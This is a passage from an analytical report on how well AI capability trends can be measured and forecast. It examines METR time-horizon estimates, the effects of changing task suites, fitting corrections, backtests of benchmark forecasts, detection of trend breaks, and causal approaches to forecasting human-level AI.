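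A time horizon measures task difficulty, though many readers take it for the length of time a model can work unattended. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's running chart of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

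### The ceiling of the task suite

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is 6.5 times the bottom, or about 2.7 doublings. That is nearly 11 months of progress if horizons double every four months, and almost 19 if they double every seven months, the pace METR measured over 2019–2025. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was even wider, from 5 to 66 hours.

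These intervals are so wide because the suite has few very long tasks. To locate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model mostly passes and longer ones that it mostly fails. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so once a model solves some of the hardest ones, almost no longer tasks remain to set the upper limit. As models saturate the suite, METR's estimates become less precise, whereas MMLU scores bunched together. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the Opus 4.6 estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

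When METR (2026) introduced version 1.1 in January 2026, it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more in the suite from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, this lowered the upper end of the interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated how long the rest would take. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) already called the enlarged suite nearly saturated, and in May it added a notice that readings above 16 hours are unreliable.

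METR pays people at least $50 an hour to attempt its tasks, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to try.

Having too few tasks made horizon estimates less reliable even well below the ceiling. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had just 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where most of 2025's progress took place. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed nearly 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, but METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because it had failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down.

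### Corrections to the curve

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty on steep curves that had made every curve a little too shallow. For the strongest models, whose data come mostly from tasks they can do, a shallower curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length, so it gives a longer horizon. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

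The review that followed found several other choices that matter more. METR gives an artificial example of how odd their effects can be. Counting every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success raises the model's success rate but lowers its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The standard curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

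| Choice or source of error | Effect on recent models' 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | often a factor of 2 either way |
| Shape of the success curve | up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, little change for most others |
| Errors in human task times | perhaps 30% lower, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |

Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks that reward optimisation, at which Opus 4.6 is unusually good. This is another case of a few tasks moving a time-horizon estimate by hours. Training on the public tasks could also produce such a result, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR's own simple checks found no sign of memorisation.

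A statistical critique from October 2026 goes further and questions the unit itself. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and let the data for 26 models determine how difficulty changes with human time. They replaced METR's equation with

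log(p/(1 − p)) = α_j − β f(log₂ t)

where α_j is the ability of model j and f is a flexible curve that can rise but not fall. Between about 2 and 30 minutes f turned out to be nearly flat, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier to achieve than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold and look identical on METR's chart. A model that crosses the flat stretch quickly has not necessarily improved faster than its predecessors.

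To test the new curves, Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on groups of tasks that they had kept out of the fit. Their methods did better than the best of METR's on all twelve measures of accuracy. The improvement came mainly from GPT-4-era models, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves almost coincide. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Their estimates of ability, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, which suggests that the chart has been a good record of ability on these tasks even where its conversion into human hours was poor. The practical danger is in the future, because difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time once the suite includes tasks that take people weeks.

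ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined the human completion times instead. METR treats these times as exact, though some are based on one or two attempts and others on none. Allowing for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

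An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its longest tasks to its best programmers, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take relative to the short ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Tom Cunningham, of METR, has raised a related worry that if the estimates used for some long tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

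### Reliability and clean tasks

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar. A programmer who checks everything can use software that fails half the time, but it is useless to a company that sends the output straight to customers. He adds that the suite is not really exhausted, since models still have plenty of room to improve when the required success rate is 80% or 95%.

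METR replies that its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so a planner interested in the pace of progress gets the same answer from either. This seems right, but it doesn't help a planner who needs the level, which for Claude Opus 4.6 differs tenfold between the two. The room that Marcus points to is also less useful than it looks, because fitting a different reasonable curve can double the 80% horizon. When METR compared its methods on tasks left out of the fit, the best predictions came from a version that gives every model the same slope. In that version, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so it adds no information about a particular model.

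Time horizons cannot yet be measured at higher success rates. In a January note, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks at each length. The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% of them were broken, no model could pass 99%, so every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

Other critics object to the tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls them contrived and the sample of human workers small and biased. METR concedes much of the criticism of its tasks, which are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be marked automatically, whereas real jobs depend on background knowledge and on other people. METR's own studies found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when a person judges the whole of their work than when it is checked automatically. METR suggests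 thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. Someone who knows the project may need much less time.

The gap between how models perform on tests and how they perform at real work may well persist, since developers can train models directly on tasks that can be graded automatically. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates the research tasks AI can finish in practice.

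In its defence, METR argues that other fields show similar growth from different starting points. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and software, all doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and operating a computer. If both horizons doubled every four months, computer use would trail software by about two years. A planner can therefore apply one field's growth rate to another only with caution, and should not assume that the two fields have similar horizons.

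METR has since tried to measure messier work directly. On 20 November 2026 it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the claim that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities have kept improving exponentially, but results were weaker on work that required judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

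That result supports the critics on an important point, since choosing what to test is a large part of research. But it comes from a small number of tasks, and tasks that need a human judge are slow and expensive to repeat. It will take several more rounds to tell whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding or just started at a lower level.

### When a new version looks like a change in progress

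A new suite fixes old faults but also creates a new measuring instrument, and the January 2026 change shows how much that can matter. METR reran older models on version 1.1, with the following results in minutes. (They predate the March correction.)

| Model | Original suite | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
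| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

When METR added tasks to its test suite, its time horizon estimates fell for most of the weak models and rose for the strong ones, which made the trend line steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the models were the same. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Someone who saw only the two doubling times could easily conclude that AI progress had sped up.

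Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, put a number on the distortion. Using the seven models measured on both versions, he fitted the line

log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon)

If b were 1, the new suite would multiply every horizon by the same factor and doubling times would not change. Costa estimates b at 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so one doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 on the new. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, which accounts for most of the apparent speed-up. But seven models are too few to estimate the slope b precisely. Costa calculates that a comparison of this size can reliably detect only slopes that differ from 1 by at least about 25%, and that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 shared models.

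Mixing suite versions distorts growth estimates most over short periods. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by 1.07 doublings on the original suite and by 0.58 on version 1.1. An analyst who combined GPT-5's horizon from the original suite with Opus 4.5's from version 1.1 would get 1.21 doublings, more than either suite gives alone. Over the longer period from GPT-4 to GPT-5, the two suites give 4.7 and 5.9 doublings, a difference that still matters but is proportionally much smaller.

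Whenever Epoch AI adds benchmarks or scores, the ECI fit re-estimates every model, so ECI users face the same problem and should compare scores only within one edition. METR's users need to see the old and new series side by side for as many models as possible, and they will need the same comparison again for the November suite.

The slope is part of Costa's wider audit of whether public data can support dated forecasts of AI progress. He assembled records for 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Developers had published too little to estimate compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026, and none of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a time horizon on version 1.1. Converting the compute trends of the previous section into task lengths therefore relies on seven data points, all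 from closed models and most of them old.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his records, or 73.2%, came from METR's time-horizon programme. That share probably exaggerates METR's dominance a little, because the 52 results match two readings, at 50% and 80%, for each of 26 systems. Counting each system once would lower it to 58%. Costa also chose his systems partly because they had the data he needed, so neither figure describes AI evaluation as a whole. Neither qualification undermines his central point that readings based on the same tasks, human timings and fitting method also share errors, so agreement among 26 of them is weaker evidence than agreement among a few from independent programmes.

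### Long trends and small differences

Both measures work best over long spans. The time horizon grew from about two seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for GPT-5, a 5,400-fold increase, or about 12 doublings. Even if the GPT-2 estimate were double the true value and the GPT-5 estimate half the true value, the actual growth would be about 14 doublings, and the estimated pace would be only about a seventh too low. The slope over two years or more is therefore the useful figure for planners, provided the models were measured on one version of METR's task suite. Near the suite's ceiling, the ECI is a better measure of frontier progress because harder benchmarks can be added to it as they appear. The time horizon is more useful for planning specifically for the automation of software work, provided the tasks resemble METR's.

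Time horizons are less reliable for comparing models of similar ability. METR sees little sense in caring whether a new model is just below the frontier or 10% or 20% above it. At a four-month doubling time, a 20% longer horizon represents about one month of progress, while the usual error is a factor of two in each direction. Models attempt the same tasks, so some of that error cancels when METR compares them, but not enough to make a 20% difference reliable. Even a doubling can be doubtful when models are near the limit of what the test can measure. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and Lee could not tell whether the jump was real acceleration or an artefact of the test.

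The ECI has a similar limit. Two models have to differ by nearly 5 points, or almost four months of progress at the frontier, before the gap clearly exceeds the error in their scores. On Ho and colleagues' own scale, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or a little over four months of progress. Another batch of tests could therefore change much of the ranking among the leaders.

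Developers now release new models every few months, so most release decisions involve differences of this size. A time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one or two weeks, which might fit within a release schedule, but the result also depends on the software and budget used to run the model and on whether the model cheated. If a new model's horizon is 20% longer than its predecessor's, that alone is not a good reason for the developer to treat it as safer or more dangerous.

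## Backtests of statistical forecasts

A planner who extends the slope of a capability index or a time-horizon chart assumes that past slopes predict later progress. A *backtest* checks that assumption by making a forecast from the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened next. Few researchers have done this for AI, and most of their tests cover forecasts only a few months ahead.

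### How to test a predictive horizon

To find out how far ahead an index can predict, a researcher picks a date, say January 2024, and sets aside everything published later. From the remaining data, and by a rule fixed beforehand, she forecasts the index three, six, twelve and twenty-four months ahead. Then she moves the date forward and repeats the exercise until the data run out. The usual summary of the misses at each distance h is the root mean squared error:

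RMSE(h) = √(average of (forecast − outcome)²)

The size of a forecast error has to be judged against how much scores usually rise over the forecast distance h. An RMSE of 8 points is good if the usual rise is 40 points, but useless if it is 5. So the researcher also scores two simple baselines, one that assumes no change and one that extends a straight line through recent readings. The predictive horizon is the largest h at which her method still has a smaller error than the baselines. AI scores nearly always rise, so over a year almost any rising forecast will beat the no-change baseline. A planner has little reason to use an elaborate method unless it also beats the straight line.

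Intervals should be scored separately. A 90% interval should contain the outcome nine times in ten, but a forecaster can always achieve that by making the interval very wide, so the researcher has to report its width as well. She also needs many forecasts. If the intervals actually contain the outcome only 70% of the time, they will still contain nine or ten outcomes in ten independent tests about 15% of the time, and so look sound.

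### Ways a backtest can mislead

Later revisions are as much of a problem for AI indices as for economic ones. A forecaster who backtests with 2024 ECI scores from a 2026 edition, for example, uses information that nobody had in 2024.

Researchers also choose benchmarks after seeing how they behaved. The benchmark collection behind Ho and colleagues' index favours widely used tests that models have not yet saturated. A test on which every model scored zero for five years would probably not have become popular, and a backtest that leaves out such tests will make forecasts look more accurate than they are.

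The number of independent tests is easy to overstate. Twelve one-year forecasts started a month apart cover only 23 months in total, so every pair overlaps. If progress speeds up midway through those months, all twelve will probably miss in the same direction. Model entries can also be near-duplicates. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) starts with 421 leaderboard entries, but each entry is a model at one reasoning setting, so a single model can appear several times. Only 96 entries have scores on all twelve of the paper's benchmarks.

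A good fit is easy to mistake for a good prediction. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports that its capability measure rises with release date (rank correlation 0.88 across 757 models), but acknowledges that almost any competent measure would pass this check. Newer models are better on nearly every test, so almost any two measures of AI ability will correlate over time.

Prediction gets much harder when the new models are stronger than any in the data, as they always are in forecasts of the AI frontier. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) compares methods for estimating a model's full benchmark score from a tenth of the questions. The methods work well on models similar to those used to fit them. But when they were fitted only to weaker models and tested on the top 30%, nearly all of them did worse than taking the model's average score on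 a random sample of questions.

### Tests on benchmark scores

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of forecasting methods in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They sorted 38 language models with scores on six benchmarks by release date and split the list into four equal parts. They then tested each method on the second, third and fourth parts in turn, each time fitting it on all the earlier parts.

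Their simplest methods predict a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date, through an S-shaped curve. The others go through an intermediate measure of general ability, z:

z = c × date + d, then score = σ(e z + f)

They tried two measures for z. One was the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. The errors for frontier models, in percentage points, were as follows.

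| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Predicting general ability first cuts the error of a date-based forecast by about a third. But Pimpale and colleagues compared the six methods only with one another, not with a no-change forecast, and some of their test periods lasted only two months. If the frontier moved by less than 8 points in such a period, a no-change forecast would have done at least as well. Only a few frontier models fall in each period, so the gap between 8.2 and 9.5 may be chance.

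They then made real forecasts, in February 2025, of agent benchmark scores in January 2026. Such scores depend heavily on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, they expected 54% from models in their own simple *harness* (the software and tools through which testers run a model) and 87% from models in the best public harnesses.

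Anthropic reported 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its release in early February 2026, so the 87% forecast was about 6 points too high. The best public result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Pimpale and colleagues cite as a reference, was 62.2%. Assuming no change from there would have given a forecast about 19 points too low, three times the error. This is a decent result for an eleven-month forecast, but it is only one forecast of one number. To score the 54% forecast, someone would have to run the models of early 2026 in the original simple harness.

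It is a little surprising that the forecast was too high, because Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, since they fitted them mostly to models from before the reasoning era. One possible explanation is that their curve assumes a perfect score is attainable. MMLU certainly has flawed questions, which would make a forecast near the top of the scale too high.

The forecast for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, was probably too low. It put the score at 0.73 in January 2026 and at 1, the level of human experts, around December. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lists four RE-Bench tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least some of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 passed them in 86% to 100% of attempts. The comparison is only suggestive because METR marked attempts as pass or fail, whereas the forecast used a continuous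 scale. The forecast's 95% interval for reaching expert level ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so few outcomes could have contradicted it.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the highest score a developer can realistically reach with a given amount of training compute. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve that should have 98% of models below it. They fitted the curve on one period and tested it on the next three months, and did this three times, up to March 2025. They scored the curves with the *pinball loss*, which penalises errors in the two directions unequally. At the 98% level, a model one point above the curve adds 49 times as much to the loss as a model one point below it, so a curve through the middle of the data scores poorly.

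Their curve's pinball loss was about a fifth lower than that of a baseline that ignores compute. The share of models below the curve missed the intended 98% by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for the baseline. On four of the six benchmarks, the error stayed within 2 points in every period. The clearest exception was competition mathematics, where too many new models landed above the curve in the first test. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable maths score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. A forecaster relying on model size alone would have missed nearly all of that increase.

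They also tested models from as late as March 2026, a year after the leaderboard closed. The best scores still fell below the old curves, again with maths as the main exception. A curve drawn much too high would also pass this test, so the result is only weak evidence that the curves were accurate. All the rolling tests stay within the range of compute that the earlier models had covered. They are useful to someone with a fixed budget, but they provide no evidence about a model trained with ten times more compute than any before it.

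The capability index has been backtested once. Ho and colleagues extended the linear trend in frontier ability from the start of September 2024 and found that it would have slightly underestimated ability over the following year. They don't give the size of the error in the text, but their two fitted slopes, 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 after, allow a rough estimate. A forecaster who started from the right value but used only the older slope would have been 0.34 units too low after a year, or about six months behind at the newer pace.

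Ho and colleagues chose that starting date as a worst case, since every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The small error is therefore encouraging, and forecasts from most other start dates in the record would probably have been more accurate. But the test covers only one year, and if the 2024 ability scores came from a fit that included later tests, the forecast used some information that wasn't available at the time. They also forecast about 4.4 units for October 2028, which nobody can score for another two years.

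### Aggregates and single tasks

The idea that overall ability is easier to predict than performance on any one task goes back at least to Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). Owen modelled scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, as a function of training compute. According to Pimpale and colleagues' summary, Owen could predict the combined score but not the scores on individual tasks.

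Part of the reason is that independent errors tend to cancel when averaged. If six tests each have an independent error of 10 points, their average has an error of 10/√6, or about 4 points. Averaging does not reduce errors that all six share, such as those that arise when an unexpected new training method changes the trend.

*Observational scaling laws and the predictability of language model performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used this regularity in the other direction. One component accounted for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, and a few components together could predict performance on other tasks, including agent tasks. The method needs benchmark results from a model family, so planners can use it to estimate the scores of a larger member of a known family but not those of a family that no developer has trained yet.

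Performance on a single task can also look unpredictable because of how testers score it. Suppose a problem has five steps and earns credit only if all five are right. A model that gets each step right half the time solves 3% of such problems. At 70% per step it solves 17%, and at 90% it solves 59%. Accuracy per step rises steadily, but the score stays low at first and then climbs sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability depend on this kind of scoring and become smooth under a different measure.

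Some forecasts remain unreliable even when the scoring method is changed. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies, including Lourie and colleagues (2025), in which scores on particular tasks were noisy and only weakly related to training loss (the prediction error minimised in training). Scaling laws predict that loss well, and developers can use it to plan a training run. But planners who need to know whether models will be able to draft contracts or find software flaws have to predict task performance from loss, which is the least reliable step in the forecast.

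More recent work suggests that using one number also loses some information. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. With the statistical models that fitted best, three factors predicted the hidden economic benchmarks better than one, reducing the squared error by an amount equal to about 4% of the variance in the scores. With another class of statistical model, one factor did better than three. All the data come from one day in July 2026, so the study measured how well some benchmarks predict others on the same date and did not test predictions of future scores.

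On balance, the evidence favours forecasting a general index and then using it to predict performance on the task, provided the index is a good one. In Pimpale and colleagues' tests, the approach that predicted Elo ratings from compute, and task performance from those ratings, did worst.

### METR's trend as a test

In early 2025, METR's trend had time horizons doubling roughly every seven months (207 days). The table extends that trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and compares the forecasts with the measured horizons of three later models. The forecasts start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own horizon, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts at 56 minutes on the original suite and 60 minutes on version 1.1.

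| Model | Months ahead | Suite | Forecast | Measured (95% interval) | Measured ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | original | 97 minutes | 138 minutes (68 to 281) | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | original | 140 minutes | 289 minutes (110 to 1,268) | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | version 1.1 | 191 minutes | 12 hours (5 to 66) | 3.8 |

In the last row, Opus 4.6 appeared 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With a doubling time of 207 days, that is 1.67 doublings, so the forecast multiplies the starting horizon of 60 minutes by 3.2. The measured horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, or 3.6 doublings above the start, so the forecast predicted a little under half of the doublings. It was 3.8 times too low, while a no-change forecast would have been 12 times too low.

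The forecasts for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 fall inside METR's intervals, so noise alone could explain those misses. The forecast for Opus 4.6 falls below METR's interval. All three forecasts are too low, and the misses grow with the forecast horizon, as they would if the assumed growth rate were too low. But the forecasts share a starting point and a growth rate, so they count as a single test.

The change of task suite makes the last forecast error look larger. Costa estimates that one doubling on the original suite corresponds to about 1.2 on version 1.1, so 3.6 doublings on version 1.1 would be about 3.0 on the original. The measured horizon would then be 2.5 times the forecast, although Costa's estimate is based on models with much shorter horizons than Opus 4.6. On METR's private tasks alone, the horizon of Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 11 minutes, or 2.3 times the forecast. The old trend was too slow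 in every comparison, but the size of the error depends on how the horizon is measured.

A better forecast was available in early 2025. METR's original report mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. Those rates give a time horizon of 5 to 14 hours for February 2026, a range that contains the measured value. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* notes that the suggestion rested on only six data points and was speculative at the time. A careful planner could reasonably have ignored it, and the shorter window looks right only in hindsight.

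Another series shows how much a forecast can depend on the date it is made. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates horizons on a separate set of machine-learning tasks and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months. Its table allows a small backtest. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the three horizons up to June 2024 gives a forecast of 22 hours for February 2026. Adding one more model, o1-preview from September 2024, raises the forecast to 71 hours. The measured value is 37.7 hours, with an interval from 21.6 to 62.4.

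Both forecasts are within a factor of two of the outcome, which is impressive that far ahead, and both are far better than assuming no change. But adding one model to the data tripled the forecast and turned an underestimate into an overestimate. The data are also weaker than METR's, because language models estimated how long each task would take a person, and the series was compiled in 2026, after the outcome was known.

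Over shorter periods, measurements may be too imprecise to score a forecast. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* observes that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released fifteen months apart, overlap substantially, although users could easily tell which was better. A researcher could not use that pair to decide whether a forecast of fast or slow progress had been right.

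### Three years ahead

METR publishes several doubling times, which differ according to how far back the data go. The last two columns show what each implies if it holds for three years. (METR calculated these before its March 2026 correction.)

| Data from | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Three-year growth, original suite | Three-year growth, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
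| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 48-fold | 48-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 100-fold | 330-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 1,100-fold | 5,000-fold |

Over three years (1,095 days), a doubling time of 196 days gives 5.6 doublings, an increase by a factor of about 48. A doubling time of 89 days gives 12.3 doublings, a factor of about 5,000.

Starting from 12 hours, 48-fold growth leads to tasks that take a person about 580 hours, or three and a half months of full-time work. Growth of 5,000-fold leads to 60,000 hours, or thirty years. A planner would prepare very differently for these two outcomes, yet both figures come from the same organisation's data and differ only in which models the analyst includes.

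Published intervals cover only a small part of this disagreement. The interval for the 2023 window on version 1.1 runs from 110-fold to 1,200-fold growth, so it excludes both 48-fold and 5,000-fold. It mainly reflects the chance that METR would have got a different answer with other tasks, and doesn't account for the chance that the growth rate will change. METR's table gives no interval for the fastest trend, which is based on the least data.

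The backtest above is mild evidence for the shorter windows, because the trend since 2019 has already proved too slow over one year. It does not show that an 89-day doubling will last for three years. The window from 2024 covers about two years. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula for technology costs, error in the estimated growth rate accounts for 60% of the expected squared error of a three-year forecast from two years of data, even if the true rate never changes. A planner can reasonably use both rates as separate scenarios and revisit them each year, since averaging them would hide the disagreement.

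METR also cannot settle the question with more measurements from version 1.1 of its suite, which is nearly saturated. Any test of the three-year projections will have to compare results across at least one more change of suite.

### Trend breaks

The forecasts in this section missed mostly because the pace of progress changed, so detecting such changes quickly would help. Ho and colleagues tested how soon they could detect a change with their index. They generated artificial data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, then fitted a line with one bend and raised an alarm if the slope at least doubled after the bend.

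With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two or three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the normal level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect.

However, the method often raises false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran it on generated data with no acceleration, it raised an alarm 38% of the time on average. Suppose progress accelerates in one period out of ten and the method catches every case. In a hundred periods, it will raise ten true alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms will be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation, which seems right.

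On the real data, the method found a 1.95-fold acceleration beginning in April 2024. This was just below the threshold, so the method would not have raised an alarm for what most analysts now regard as a real change. A lower threshold would have caught it but produced even more false alarms. Planners who wait for certainty will learn of the change a year or more after it began, but rewriting a five-year plan at every alarm will waste a lot of effort.

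### Forecasting from causes

Some researchers conclude that planners should rely less on trends and more on reasoning about what drives them. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) supports this view with examples of past failures. In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated how susceptible different jobs were to automation, and expected computers to do well only where a programmer could write down rules for every contingency. A few years later, a popular view held that AI was essentially a tool for prediction. A 2016 table of what AI could do left out programming, mathematics and answering questions. In each case, people assumed that future AI would be a better version of current AI, and new methods proved them wrong.

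Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. He objects to using it for tasks on which current systems score near zero. A straight line fitted to near-zero scores predicts zero forever or puts success centuries away, but scores on past benchmarks have not followed that pattern.

For such tasks, Erdil starts from the human brain, which proves that some algorithm can do them with limited resources. He estimates that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by age thirty. Developers already use more than that to train a model, but they lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one with a search that took at most about 10⁴⁵ operations. Erdil assumes that the search effort still needed is equally likely to fall anywhere, on a logarithmic scale, between what developers have used so far (10²⁶ to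 10³⁰ operations) and 10⁴⁵. If total computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those fifteen to nineteen powers of ten, which gives a probability of up to 20%. He halves this to allow for doubts about the model and arrives at a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, before adding something for engineers' advantages over evolution.

One merit of the calculation is that readers can dispute each step, but its answer depends largely on the upper limit. If the limit were 10⁴⁰ and developers had reached 10³⁰, the same three powers of ten would make up 30% of the range instead of 20%. Backtests cannot determine which limit is right, because nobody has yet observed a success.

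Causal forecasts also have a mixed record. The Biological Anchors report, which is a causal forecast, did well on spending and hardware prices but badly on algorithmic efficiency. An advantage of the approach is that analysts could check the components separately and replace the faulty one long before the final forecast date.

Reasoning from causes is also the only way to anticipate a break before it appears in the data. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues that growth since 2024 has been fast because developers have been moving more of their compute into reinforcement learning. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute this way can raise the share tenfold and then severalfold again, but once the share reaches half, it can at most double. On this argument, the rapid growth should fade in 2026 or 2027. The prediction is specific enough to test. The ECI showed no clear slowdown up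 to September 2026, though one that began that summer would not be visible yet.

Both approaches must assume that the measured quantity represents what people care about. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that extrapolation has worked reasonably well in related fields, such as computer chips, but that the link between benchmark scores and general intelligence is unclear. Backtesting forecasts of an index does not test that link, even if the forecasts prove perfectly accurate.

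### How far the tests reach

For planning, the backtests support forecasting a general capability index about a year ahead, with a real chance that the pace of progress changes in the meantime. A three-year plan relies on an assumption about growth that no test of a capability forecast has checked over that long a period. These methods are of little use for release decisions over any time span, because an 8-point error is large compared with the usual difference between two successive models, and the developer can quickly run the benchmark on the finished model.

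The table counts forecasts that share a starting date or a stretch of time as one test. The figures for SWE-bench Verified and the two time-horizon series come from the comparisons above.

| Indicator | Longest distance tested | Error | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores from release date (Pimpale and colleagues) | a few months, in some cases two | 8 points with the best method | at most 3 |
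| SWE-bench Verified with the best harness (Pimpale and colleagues) | 11 months | 6 points too high | 1 |
| Score attainable with a given amount of compute (Zhang and colleagues) | 3 months | share of models below the curve off by 2.2 points on average | 3 |
| The same curves, as an upper limit only | up to 12 months | held, except mainly in maths | 1 |
| General capability score (Ho and colleagues) | 12 months | slightly too low | 1 |
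| METR 50% time horizon | 11 months | 3.8 times too low, or about 2.5 after adjusting for the new suite | 1 |
| WeirdML time horizon | 20 months | between 1.7 times too low and 1.9 times too high | 1, on data compiled afterwards |
| Algorithmic efficiency (Biological Anchors) | 5 years | 65-fold too low | 1 |
| Capability score or METR time horizon three years ahead | never tested | unknown | 0 |
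| Scores of models trained with far more compute than any in the data | never tested | unknown | 0 |
| Date of human-level AI, from trends or from causes | not yet testable | unknown | 0 |

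## How well people have forecast AI progress

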